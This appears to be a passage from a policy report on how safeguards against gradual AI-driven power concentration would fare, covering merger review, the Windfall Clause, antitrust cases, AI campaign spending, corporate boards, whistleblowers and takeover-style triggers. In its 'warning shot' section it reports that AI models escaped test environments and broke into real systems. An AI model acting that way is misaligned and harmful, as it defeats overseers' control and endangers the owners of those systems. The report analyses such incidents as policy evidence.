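The group in the worked example can grow ten per cent a year by selling and building more, without buying other companies, so merger review may never be triggered in the 33 years. Antitrust lawsuits over a company's existing dominance don't require a merger, so they belong with the safeguards that are always in force.

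If the group buys competitors, it can make several purchases before officials presume harm. Under the American merger guidelines of 2023, they presume that a merger is unlawful if it adds more than 100 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index and either leaves the index above 1,800 or gives the merged firm more than 30% of the market. A merger of firms with shares of a% and b% adds 2ab points. Amazon has 26% of the cloud market, so buying a firm with 2% would add 104 points, but would leave the index at only about 1,450 and Amazon's share at 28%. A second such purchase would bring Amazon to exactly 30%, so only the third would meet the test. Officials are also supposed to consider a series of purchases together, which is a step towards the cumulative triggers needed when change is slow.

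Companies have also found ways to get most of the benefits of a merger without formally merging. In 2024 Microsoft paid the start-up Inflection about $650 million, mainly to license its models, and hired its founders and most of its staff. Google made a similar deal with Character.AI for a reported $2.7 billion. In 2025 Meta paid about $14 billion for a non-voting 49% stake in Scale AI and hired its chief executive. At the end of that year, Nvidia agreed to pay a reported $20 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the rival chip designer Groq's technology and hired Groq's founder.

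In the United States, companies generally don't have to notify the authorities when they buy non-voting shares or hire people. The authorities can still investigate such deals, but they have to find out about them and move quickly. Britain's competition authority decided that the Inflection deal counted as a merger, but cleared it because Inflection was a weak competitor. Competitive strength is the right thing to assess in the chatbot market, but it doesn't reveal much about who is gaining power over the economy.

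### Profit brackets in the Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes a level trigger designed for concentrated wealth. An AI company would promise to give away part of its profits if they ever became enormous. In the paper's example, the company gives nothing while its annual profit is below 0.1% of world output. It gives 1% of any profit between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% of any between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above that.

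The brackets are shares of world output, so they measure almost exactly what the worked example describes, and ordinary growth doesn't make them obsolete. The result depends heavily on the number of companies. The table assumes that all the group's income is profit and that the payments don't slow its growth.

| Year | Group's share of world income | Part of its profit that one company gives away | Part that ten equal companies give away |
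|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 16% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 10% | 18% | 0.9% |
| 20 | 20% | 34% | 10% |
| 33 | 50% | 44% | 16% |

A single company would have to give away a large part of its profit from the first year on, while ten companies with the same combined profit would give almost nothing for the first ten years. By year 33, the ten companies together would still keep 42% of the world's income, compared with 28% for the single company. The clause was meant for one huge winner, so a few dozen owners could avoid most of the required giving without intending to. Drafters could fix this by basing the brackets on signatories' combined profits.

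The clause also doesn't change who controls the company, and no leading developer is known to have signed it. Signing was supposed to be easy while large profits seemed remote, but the most profitable technology companies already earn roughly 0.1% of world output, or about $120 billion a year.

### Contracts and promises that depend on AGI

Under an earlier agreement, Microsoft would have lost its rights to OpenAI's later technology once OpenAI's board declared that the company had reached AGI. *The Information* reported in 2024 that the companies had also agreed on a financial test, which defined AGI as systems able to earn $100 billion in profits. That test would have made the trigger a fixed level of profit, and the group in the worked example earns sixty times that amount in its first year.

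In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. This was a sensible improvement, because OpenAI had a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft had one to deny it. In April 2026, before anyone had used this trigger, the companies changed the terms again so that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft run until 2030 regardless of the technology's progress, which made the trigger much less important.

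The contract was meant to divide money and technology between two companies, not to protect the public, but it is still useful evidence about safeguards that depend on declaring that AGI has arrived. Both companies had excellent lawyers and billions of dollars at stake, and they ended up preferring a fixed date to an argument about whether AGI had arrived. That argument would be even harder to settle if progress were smooth, with a slightly better system every few months.

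OpenAI's 2018 charter commits the company to stop competing with a project and start helping it if the project is safety-conscious, shares OpenAI's values and comes close to building AGI first. The charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical condition for triggering this commitment.

OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a rival close to building AGI, and to help it instead, was meant to prevent a reckless race at the end. OpenAI would have to judge whether the rival shared its values, was close to AGI, and was ahead, then give up its own business based on those judgements. If progress is gradual, "close" could describe several companies for many years. OpenAI has not publicly invoked the promise. If it did, two of the leading developers would become partners, which would reduce the danger of a race by leaving fewer independent companies.

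### Threats to sabotage a rival's AI

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states already deter one another from seizing dominance through AI. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. A state that sees a rival making a bid for dominance can sabotage it, first covertly, for example by hacking a training run, and if necessary by attacking data centres. In their account, no state makes such a bid because each expects its rivals to sabotage it.

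Critics have focused on the trigger. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that states would struggle to see how close a rival was to a breakthrough, and might miss it or attack over a false alarm. David Abecassis argues in *Refining MAIM* that deterrence needs a clear line, set early enough to leave time for a response. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that states can make the lines clearer by talking to each other, and that the alternatives are worse.

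The critics' case is stronger on the smooth path. Sabotage is close to an act of war, so a government needs a reason for it that its allies and voters will accept. A rival whose share of the world's computing power rises by one percentage point in a year hasn't made a "bid" for anything. Powell's model also suggests that a state losing ground this slowly is better off keeping the peace.

Deterrence might still prevent the sudden leap it is meant to stop, which would be a considerable achievement. But it works only between states, so it wouldn't stop a ruler from replacing soldiers and officials with obedient machines.

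### Waiting for a warning shot

Many people who expect institutions to respond in time are counting on a "warning shot", an accident or attack bad enough to frighten everyone but small enough to recover from. This is an informal event trigger that isn't written down anywhere, and nobody is responsible for acting on it.

Something like a warning shot came in the summer of 2026. Johnson reports that models from several leading companies escaped their test environments and that some broke into real computer systems. The response was quick compared with earlier safeguards. OpenAI delayed its training, and Anthropic later gave outside evaluators much the same access to its models as its own employees have. So warning shots can prompt companies to act, at least when the danger is easy to notice.

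People concluded from these incidents that AI systems might get out of control. The usual remedy is to let fewer people use the most capable models. This is reasonable when a model can hack, but it leaves those models with their developers and perhaps a few officials. A warning about loss of control can therefore slightly increase the danger of concentrated power. Outside evaluators reduce this problem, as long as they are also allowed to examine what the company's leaders are using the models for.

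A warning shot about power would have to be something like a cancelled election or an AI company caught giving its chief executive secret control of a weapon. Both are possible, and South Korea's reaction to martial law suggests the response could be swift. But people gaining power by small legal steps have strong reasons to avoid such a blunder. In the worked example, the first thing most people would notice is the fall in their own income, which begins in year 26.

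### The triggers compared

| Safeguard | Kind of trigger | When it acts in the worked example | Whether power is still divided, and what the safeguard does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's threshold for automated research | Speed or level, which the company declares | When AI research doubles its pace or AI can replace the researchers, whatever the group's share | Probably in the first case, less surely in the second; brings monitoring and outside review, but no compulsory pause |
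| OpenAI's High and Critical capabilities | Mostly level | When a model reaches the ability, even slowly | Probably; delays models that could help with attacks |
| Google DeepMind's critical capability levels | Level and speed | When a model reaches the ability, or AI research speeds up | Probably; might catch mass manipulation |
| EU AI Act | Level, or designation by the Commission | Year 0 | Yes; requires testing, security and incident reports |
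| California and New York laws | Level, then events for incident reports | Year 0 | Yes; requires published safety plans, but slow change causes no incident |
| Merger review | Event | Never, if the group grows without buying rivals | Can block a purchase, but not growth |
| Windfall Clause | Level | Year 0 for one company, after year 10 on any scale for ten | Yes; spreads income but not control, and has no known signatories among leading developers |
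| Microsoft and OpenAI's agreement | Declaration, which experts verify | No date | Divides rights between two companies |
| OpenAI's charter promise | Declaration | No date | Would turn two competitors into partners |
| Threat of sabotage (MAIM) | Event, as rival states judge it | Probably never | Restrains states, but not rulers at home |
| Warning shot | Event | Perhaps year 26, when other people's incomes begin to fall | Barely; the response depends on what frightened people |

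## Testing safeguards that are always in force

The government can sue a monopolist in any year, and voters, company boards and employees can also act without waiting for a threshold to be crossed. These checks can't fail because of a missed trigger, but they can weaken every year while staying the same on paper. An assessor needs to know what each check relies on, whether that is eroding, and what happened when somebody last used the check.

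### Competition law

Merely having a monopoly is legal in the United States. To win a monopoly case, the government has to prove that a company has monopoly power and gained or kept it by means other than competing well. Competition law therefore relies on officials willing to sue, judges willing to impose a real remedy, and a market that doesn't change beyond recognition before the case ends.

The three largest recent cases against technology companies took three and a half to five years to reach a remedy or a defeat. *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (Vaheesan, 2026) covers the two against Google, and *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC's Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) covers the Federal Trade Commission's case against Meta.

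| Case | Filed | Ruling | Remedy | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, search | October 2020 | August 2024, against Google | September 2025, no breakup | Both sides are appealing |
| Google, advertising technology | January 2023 | April 2025, against Google | September 2026, no breakup | Google is appealing |
| Meta | 2020 | November 2025, for Meta | None | The Commission is appealing |

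Meta won because its market had changed. The Commission argued that Meta had bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014 to eliminate future rivals, although the Commission had reviewed both deals at the time and allowed them. The law behind the lawsuit allows court orders only against ongoing or imminent violations, so the judge asked whether Meta currently had monopoly power. By 2025 people were using TikTok and YouTube as substitutes for Facebook and Instagram. When India banned TikTok in 2020, use of Facebook and Instagram there rose sharply. The same court's opinions of 2021 and 2022 had not mentioned TikTok, according to Dechert's *FTC v. Meta Platforms* (2025). Meta now tells the appeal court that friends' posts make up less than 15% of Facebook's feed and 5% of Instagram's, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026).

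Google lost both of its cases but kept its businesses. In the search case, *United States v. Google LLC*, Judge Mehta (2025) wrote that generative AI had "changed the course of this case". No witness at the first trial had called chatbots a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedies hearing spent most of their testimony on that threat. Mehta barred Google from exclusive distribution contracts for six years and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. He applied the ban to Google's Gemini app as well, so that Google's dominance in search would not carry over into AI. Google may still pay Apple and others to make its search engine the default.

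Vaheesan, whose institute supported the government in court, thinks both judges left Google with the tools it had used to break the law. Reason Foundation's *Google avoids court-ordered breakup as AI revitalizes competition* disagrees, arguing that AI is bringing back the competition the government wanted. The search remedy does not seem to have frightened investors. According to ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026), the value of Google's parent company rose by $1.3 trillion in the following year, though enthusiasm for AI probably explains much of that.

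It is less clear whether AI has dispersed power over information or moved it to a new company. OpenAI calculated that ChatGPT had about 85% of the American chatbot market in December 2024. That share alone adds more than 7,200 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, far above the total of 1,150 that OpenRouter's figures gave for AI models. Mehta still found the market "highly competitive", with many newcomers and constant changes in who had the best model. A young market can be both concentrated and competitive, but the competition may fade while the market stays just as concentrated.

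The courts would be fast enough in the worked example. The search case took five years from filing to remedy, and in that time the growing group's share of income would rise from 5% to 7%. After six more years for the remedy to run, the share would be about 11%, and the deadline of year 26 would still be many years away. Meta won its case because its market changed quickly, and a monopoly that lasted for decades would have more trouble using that defence.

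A bigger difficulty is what the law counts as a violation. Courts usually look for a share of at least 60% in one market, but a group of companies could together earn half of all income without any of them reaching 60% in any market. Gradual steps are also hard to challenge, because several appeal courts have rejected the idea that a series of individually lawful acts can add up to a violation, according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress could change the law. One bill would stop companies with more than half of a market from buying likely competitors, adding to merger rules that look mainly at individual deals.

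Judges are also reluctant to break up companies. According to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, the government has tried three times to break up a large technology company and failed each time, with trials against Amazon and Apple still to come. Competition law can keep markets open to newcomers, as it may have done for chatbots, but there is little recent evidence that it can take power away from a company that already has it.

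### Legislatures and AI money

Legislatures can change almost any rule that others have to follow. To work as a safeguard, they need members who fear losing voters more than losing donors and who know enough about AI to write effective laws.

The American midterm elections of November 2026 tested the first of these. AI companies and investors funded super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. These super PACs spent $79 million across 68 seats in Congress, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The opposing network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards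 and has substantial backing from Anthropic.

Leading the Future and Public First had their biggest fight over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, who ran in a Democratic primary in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. After that, the networks spent more cautiously. A week before the November vote, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

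Leading the Future spent the most on such a race in South Carolina, where it put $4.8 million behind a Republican Senate candidate. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". The cryptocurrency industry, which had pioneered this kind of spending, also did badly. White (2026) reported in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that, in the twelve competitive races with a result by the next morning, the AI and cryptocurrency industries had spent $74.7 million on losing sides and $28.3 million on winning ones.

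The win rates that the committees advertise are a poor way to judge such spending. The main crypto network claimed a success rate of about 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separates the safe races from the competitive ones, and finds that the network's candidates won all 74 races where they were already the favourites and 10 of the 18 competitive races. Giving money to safe candidates can still buy gratitude and access, but their wins don't show that the donor can decide elections. White thinks that much of the network's influence in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of its dominance, and that this dominance is now much weaker.

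Voters were even clearer about data centres. They took the restrictive side in 40 of 41 local ballot measures (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). They approved five complete bans and twelve partial ones. Ohio had 21 of the measures. In a poll cited by Trapnell (2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*), 71% of Ohioans wanted a temporary ban on new construction. Texas elected a governor who had called for a pause and a senator who wants to end a data-centre tax exemption that may cost the state $3.3 billion (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*).

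This is good evidence that AI money does not yet control American elections, but weaker evidence that voters will prevent a concentration of power. Voters objected mainly to electricity bills, water use and noise, and a company that loses a vote in one town can build in another. None of the measures affects who owns the models or what the owners may do with them.

The sums were also tiny for an industry that invests close to $1 trillion a year. If campaign spending grew as fast as the group's income in the worked example, $79 million would become about $1.1 billion by year 26, for the same number of seats in Congress. More money might annoy more voters, as it seems to have done in 2026. But donors learn from experience, and Sledge describes them as already becoming less conspicuous.

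Lobbying between elections attracts less attention, and its results are mixed. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a strict AI safety bill that much of the industry had opposed, and a year later he signed a milder one. But in July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year halt to state AI regulation from a budget bill, although several large technology companies had wanted the halt. Elections can fail as a check in other ways, as the slow weakening of democracy in Hungary showed, but in the United States political spending by AI companies has not so far overcome that check.

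### When regulators need the companies they regulate

Lawmakers and regulators also have to understand what they are regulating. Regulatory dependence means that a government relies on the companies it oversees for the tools, information or expertise it needs to oversee them. This can happen without bribery or bad intentions, because AI companies pay far more than governments do, know their own systems best, and make products that can process a thousand-page safety report in minutes.

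For years, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying Boeing's aircraft. FAA officials did not fully understand the 737 MAX's flight-control software, which contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Regulators around the world grounded the plane, and Congress tightened the certification rules in 2020. But it took two disasters to expose the FAA's dependence on Boeing, and a slow shift of power may never cause a disaster that would expose it.

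AI could deepen this dependence, because an agency might use a company's model to decide whether that company had obeyed the law. Suppose the agency loses 10% of its experts each year and doesn't replace them. About a third would remain after ten years, and 6% after 26. Reports would still come out on time, perhaps faster than before, but by then hardly anyone could tell whether they were right.

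Britain's AI Security Institute employs its own researchers to test models, which shows that governments can build expertise, but it still relies on developers for access. The review of Anthropic's research threshold had a similar limit, because METR could not publish some of the company forecasts it had seen. Agencies can reduce the risk of relying on a supplier by checking its model against another company's, or by running open-weight models on government computers. An agency needs to be able to notice a wrong answer and work without its supplier for a while. Using no AI at all would probably make it fall behind the companies even faster.

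### Boards that can overrule the company's leaders

OpenAI and Anthropic both have unusual arrangements that are supposed to put the public interest ahead of profit. These arrangements rely on a few people being well informed, independent of the chief executive, and prepared to use their powers.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it created a company that capped investors' returns, with anything above the cap going to the non-profit. A reorganisation in October 2025 removed the cap. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, then owned about 26% of the company but could appoint and remove all of the company's directors. A Foundation committee can also stop the release of a model it considers unsafe. OpenAI had planned to end the non-profit's control, but dropped the plan after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had a large part in the outcome.

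The two boards had almost the same members at the time of the reorganisation, so the Foundation can hardly act as an independent check. Its powers also failed their hardest test, in November 2023, when the non-profit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were gone. The board had full legal authority, but the company could not operate without its employees and investors.

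Anthropic gave the power to choose a majority of its directors to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. But it also allowed a large enough majority of shareholders to change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, so the strength of this safeguard depends a good deal on who owns the shares.

Anthropic's share offering on 19 November 2026 raised about $81 billion, and the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) puts the company's value at the end of that day at roughly $1.75 trillion. At that price, the shares it sold were about 5% of the company, so the new shareholders are far from being able to override the trust on their own. But existing owners can gradually sell to funds with no particular attachment to the company's mission, and every director the trust chooses will have to explain to investors why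 a delay is worth the cost.

A stock market listing also brings a new check, because companies can face lawsuits and penalties for misleading investors. Anthropic disclosed in a stock market filing, without a separate announcement, that it had met its threshold for automated research. Securities law may have prompted a disclosure that Anthropic's safety policy would have left to the company's judgement.

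Even a perfectly independent trust would only partly solve the problem. It could restrain a reckless chief executive, but it has no duty to make the company less powerful, and control of the world's most important company would still rest with a few trustees. The evidence so far is that these arrangements give way when large financial interests or most of the staff oppose them.

### Employees who object, resign or speak out

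The staff who brought Altman back used their enormous leverage on behalf of their chief executive, but employees can also use such leverage against one. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google let it expire. In 2024 Google dismissed about 50 people after protests over a contract with the Israeli government, and kept the contract. Much else had changed in those six years, including the job market for programmers, so we can infer little about AI from the comparison, but it does show that employees' influence can fade while their legal rights stay the same.

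Several people left the leading AI companies in the autumn of 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

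On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information. OpenAI denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers reject this account and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had communicated with it.

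Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages. A company needs to protect its secrets, and one that could never dismiss safety staff would be easy to steal from. But the three also wrote that they feared OpenAI's communication about the dismissals was discouraging open disagreement. If other researchers now hesitate to answer an evaluator's questions, the check is weaker whichever account is true.

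When staff who care about safety leave AI companies, the public becomes more aware of the danger, but fewer people remain inside who might refuse to take part. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, urged such staff to leave. Doing so will make it harder for the companies to build dangerous systems as long as those staff are hard to replace. Once the companies can easily replace them, their absence will mostly help whoever wants fewer objections.

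Exposing a secret takes only one person, so whistleblowing can remain a safeguard even after deep cuts in staff. If 500 people know about a secret plan and each has a 1% chance of revealing it, the chance that somebody does is 99%. It is still 92% with 250 people, but falls to 39% with 50 and 5% with five. Automating research and management therefore weakens this safeguard only slightly at first, but severely once few people remain. California's AI law protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks, but its definition of such risks leaves out a gradual gain in power, so a worker who reported such a gain might not be protected.

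### What extra time is worth

There is a strong case that all these checks work better when change is gradual. If AI transformed the world within a year, courts could not finish a case in time, there might be no election, and employees would have to decide in days whether to risk their careers. In the 26 years before the worked example's deadline, Americans would vote in 13 congressional elections. If a competition case failed, the government could bring another, and legislators could fix the law in between. Within a few years, voters went from hardly noticing data centres to banning some of them. Meta's rivals also had time to grow, and TikTok did more than the government to loosen Meta's hold on social media.

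This case is convincing if the checks don't weaken over time. Suppose a check has a 10% chance each year of stopping a dangerous concentration of power. The table compares a check that stays at 10% with one whose chance falls by a tenth each year, to 9%, then 8.1%, and so on.

| Time available | Chance of success if the check stays strong | Chance if it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 65% | 49% |
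| 26 years | 94% | 62% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 64% |

The weakening check's chance of success is barely higher in the last row than in the row before it. Most of that chance comes in the first decade, when the danger is smallest and easiest to ignore. The numbers are invented, but they show why the argument from time depends on how fast each check weakens.

Competition law depends most on time. Judges need years to decide cases and rivals need years to build an alternative, but both can restrain a company that could do without them. Legislatures also benefit from time, provided that elections still decide who governs and lawmakers can get advice from people the industry doesn't pay. Company boards benefit less, because more time also gives executives and shareholders more chances to change how the company is governed.

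Employees' power to refuse depends almost entirely on their still being needed, as does the power to strike or bargain over taxes. A regulator stays independent only as long as it keeps staff who can do the work themselves. Courts and legislatures depend on people indirectly, because someone has to carry out a judgment against a powerful company or make a defeated president leave. If machines controlled by the losing side do that work, additional years won't help.

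## Designing measurements and rules for slow change

An investor can take control of a company by bidding for all its shares at once, usually above the market price, or by buying a few at a time. Several countries limit the slower method, and their rules are probably the best-tested law on gradual gains in control. Competition law and constitutions contain similar rules. All of these rules count changes over months or years, so they don't depend on a merger, an accident or any other single event.

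### Limits on creeping takeovers

Australian law forbids anyone to take more than 20% of the votes in a listed company except in certain ways, such as a bid open to every shareholder. Another exception, for "creeping", lets an investor who has held at least 19% of the votes for six months buy more, as long as the new holding is at most three percentage points above the holding six months earlier (*Corporations Act 2001*, AustLII).

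Other places allow less. The limits below come from *Response to Question on Notice* (2023), a comparison by Australia's Takeovers Panel. The last column shows how soon an investor buying at the fastest permitted pace could hold half the votes.

| Place | Takeover rules apply above | Permitted creep | Time to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 20% | 3 points in six months | 5 years |
| Hong Kong | 30% | 2 points in 12 months | 10 years |
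| Singapore | 30% | 1 point in six months | 10 years |
| United Kingdom | 30% | None | Needs a bid or another exception |

Hong Kong measures the two points from the investor's lowest holding in the previous 12 months, according to Legal 500's *Hong Kong Mergers Acquisitions*. A calendar-year limit would let the investor buy two points in December and two more in January.

In *Evaluating Creeping Acquisitions*, Da Silva Rosa, Kingsbury and Yermack (2015) read roughly 50,000 shareholding notices and found 242 cases in Australia between 2003 and 2013 of investors gradually increasing their stakes in companies. The typical buyer gained about 1.5 percentage points every six months, half of what the law allows. The researchers suspect that many buyers went slowly on purpose, because faster buying would have alerted other investors and raised the price. The billionaire James Packer raised his stake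 in the casino company Crown from 37% to 50% in three years.

Most buyers stopped at around 30%, which can be enough to control a company. In a sample of widely held Australian companies, only 44% of the shares were voted in director elections, so a shareholder with 23% could have outvoted everyone else. Britain used to let large shareholders add one percentage point a year to their stakes, but abolished the allowance in 1998 after a controversial takeover that used it.

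Da Silva Rosa and his co-authors saw no pressing reason to change the Australian rule. Shareholders get plenty of notice, since anyone with 5% of the votes must announce each change of a percentage point or more within two business days, and those who dislike the new owner can sell. Citizens can't sell their stake in a country, so a limit on the pace of change helps them only if someone uses the extra time to act, or if a ceiling like Britain's stops the gradual accumulation altogether.

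### Adding up small acquisitions

A company can also grow by buying many small firms. The French lens maker Essilor made more than 250 acquisitions in the twenty years before its 2018 merger with Luxottica. By then, it had about 45% of the world market for prescription lenses. According to the OECD's *Serial Acquisitions and Industry Roll-ups* (2023), most such purchases are too small for companies to have to report them.

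Since January 2026, Australia has added up a company's small acquisitions when deciding whether to review them. According to *About thresholds and exemptions*, a guide from the country's competition authority, the ACCC, a company with Australian revenue of at least A$500 million must notify the authority and wait for approval once the firms it has bought in the same market over three years have a combined revenue of A$10 million. If it buys firms with revenue of A$3 million each, the fourth within three years brings the total to A$12 million and triggers a review. But if it buys one every 13 months, the three-year total never passes A$9 million, and after thirty years it will have bought more than 25 firms without a review. Firms with less than A$2 million in revenue don't count toward the total.

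American officials have had a looser version since 2023. Their merger guidelines allow them to examine a series of acquisitions as a whole, and the Trump administration kept the guidelines, as Covington's *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2025) notes. Snyder's *The 2023 Merger Guidelines and High-Tech Merger Enforcement* (2026) reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft began 41 acquisitions between January 2024 and June 2026, and that the agencies didn't sue to block any of them. The agencies never used the provision on series of acquisitions, although eight of Alphabet's deals involved AI.

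Snyder's explanation is that officials have to prove in advance a harm that may appear only years after the deal. They do better in monopoly cases, where the evidence already exists. He considers other explanations too, but whichever is right, a trigger for slow change should depend on a sum that anybody can check, and officials should have to judge the harm only after the trigger is met. The OECD found no consensus that serial acquisitions do harm that existing law can't handle, which is another reason to make the first step an inquiry.

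### Powers and offices that expire

A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. This shifts the burden of winning a vote from those who want to remove a power to those who want to keep it. It would counter the ratchet in Howell's model, in which a legislature can refuse a president new powers but can't take back old ones.

The United States recently had a serious test of whether Congress would let a valued government power expire. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let agencies collect foreigners' messages without a court order for each target. Michigan Public (2026) reported that, by the government's own estimate, this power contributed to over 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing. Congress rejected longer renewals and passed short extensions, then let the power lapse on 12 June 2026.

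So a sunset clause can end even a power that a government values highly. But the surveillance continued because a court had approved another year of it in March, and that approval remained valid after the law expired, as EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) explains. Two senior senators had also urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). A sunset clause for military or police AI should therefore also end existing authorisations, after a short period for winding them down.

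Term limits need even less measurement, because anyone can count the years. Since 1951, the American constitution has barred anyone from being elected president more than twice. Elsewhere, Vladimir Putin got round a limit by serving as prime minister for four years before returning to the presidency, and China abolished its limit in 2018. Both moves were at least visible, which is a large part of a term limit's value.

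Governments could apply the same idea to suppliers. A contract for the AI that runs a tax office might end after five years, with renewal only if another supplier had shown that it could take over. Switching is expensive and causes mistakes, so the rule makes most sense for systems that a state can't do without. The rule also gives officials a regular opportunity to punish a supplier that has refused them something, so courts should be able to review the reasons for each decision.

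### Short and long windows in the worked example

Suppose a trigger goes off when the group's share of all income has risen by d percentage points within w years. In the worked example, the share w years ago was e^(−0.07w) times today's, so the trigger goes off when the share reaches

d / (1 − e^(−0.07w)).

A rise of two points in one year first occurs when the group's share reaches 2 / 0.068, or just under 30%. That happens after about 25 years, only months before the year-26 deadline. A rise of five points over any ten years first occurs when the share reaches 5 / 0.503, or 10%, after about ten years. That leaves 16 years before the deadline, enough time for three lawsuits as long as the one over Google's search business.

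The comparison is slightly unfair, because a limit of two points a year also allows much faster change than a limit of five points in ten years. A limit of half a point in one year would be triggered in year 6, sooner than either, but it would also produce many false alarms. If each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of one point, the half-point limit would be triggered in more than one year out of three even when nothing was really changing.

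The table adds the slower version of the example, in which the group grows 5% a year and everyone else 2%.

| Trigger | Worked example | Slower version | Chance of a false alarm each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points in one year | Year 25, at 30% | Never | 8% |
| 0.5 points in one year | Year 6, at 7% | Year 55, at 21% | 36% |
| 5 points in any ten years | Year 10, at 10% | Year 59, at 24% | 0.02% |
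| 5 points above the starting share | Year 10, at 10% | Year 25, at 10% | 0.02% |

A long window allows a strict limit with few false alarms. But even the ten-year trigger would never go off if the group grew less than two percentage points a year faster than everyone else. The trigger in the last row avoids this problem by always comparing the share with its level in the same starting year. Its weakness is that a government that dislikes the result can choose a new starting year. Using both long triggers would be sensible.

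Accurate measurements can also cause false alarms. American health care spending rose by about four percentage points as a share of national output between 2000 and 2010, and this did not lead to anyone taking over the country. Grime and Lukic (2026), in *Merger Control 2026*, give the example of an investment fund whose purchase of a small European parts supplier might be counted together with an unrelated Australian purchase two years earlier. Broad rules also create more work. Australia's competition authority received 158 merger notifications and waiver requests in the first quarter of its new regime, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *New merger regime first quarter insights*.

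The first response should therefore be mild enough to do little harm if it proves mistaken. A five-point change in ten years might oblige the companies to open their ownership records and a parliamentary committee to publish an explanation within six months. A ten-point change might suspend further acquisitions until a court or legislature allowed them. If crossing the first threshold led straight to a breakup, officials would find reasons never to report that it had been crossed.

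### Split holdings and the choice of who measures

If ten companies make up the growing group and each gains half a point in ten years, the group gains five points, but no single company reaches a five-point limit. Takeover law addresses this problem by counting people who secretly act together as one buyer. Britain, Hong Kong and Singapore presume that certain people, such as spouses, are acting together unless they can show otherwise. In Hong Kong, the presumption extends to companies in which the bidder controls a third of the votes.

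A similar presumption for AI could cover companies that share a large owner, or that depend on one another for most of their computers or revenue. It will sometimes be wrong, since an AI developer may rent computers from a cloud company that is trying to drive it out of business. But companies can prove their independence more easily than an outsider can disprove it, so it is reasonable to put the burden of proof on them.

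An agency that plans to measure AI companies also needs explicit authority from the legislature to collect the figures, or it may lose its data in the first lawsuit. In 2025, American officials introduced a merger form that asked for more information about each deal. A federal court in Texas struck it down in February 2026, and an appeals court refused to suspend that ruling while the case continued, according to McDermott's *US M&A activity*.

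Companies shouldn't be the only ones to measure themselves, since they have reasons to report low figures. But a government has similar reasons to understate how much it depends on a supplier. It would be safest for two bodies that answer to different people to produce each figure from separate records and publish any disagreement. A statistical office and an auditor who reports to parliament would be a reasonable pair.

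### Four indicators to start with

With a long list of indicators, anyone can find one that supports their view. These four cover most of the routes to power, and someone could start collecting data on them now.

| Indicator | Where the figures would come from | Known flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI computing power that the five largest owners hold, and who decides how to use it | Chip sales, company accounts, data-centre permits, electricity use | Estimates have wide ranges; renters may control computers they don't own |
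| Share of state revenue from the ten largest taxpayers | Tax authority, without names | Secrecy laws; companies can shift profits abroad |
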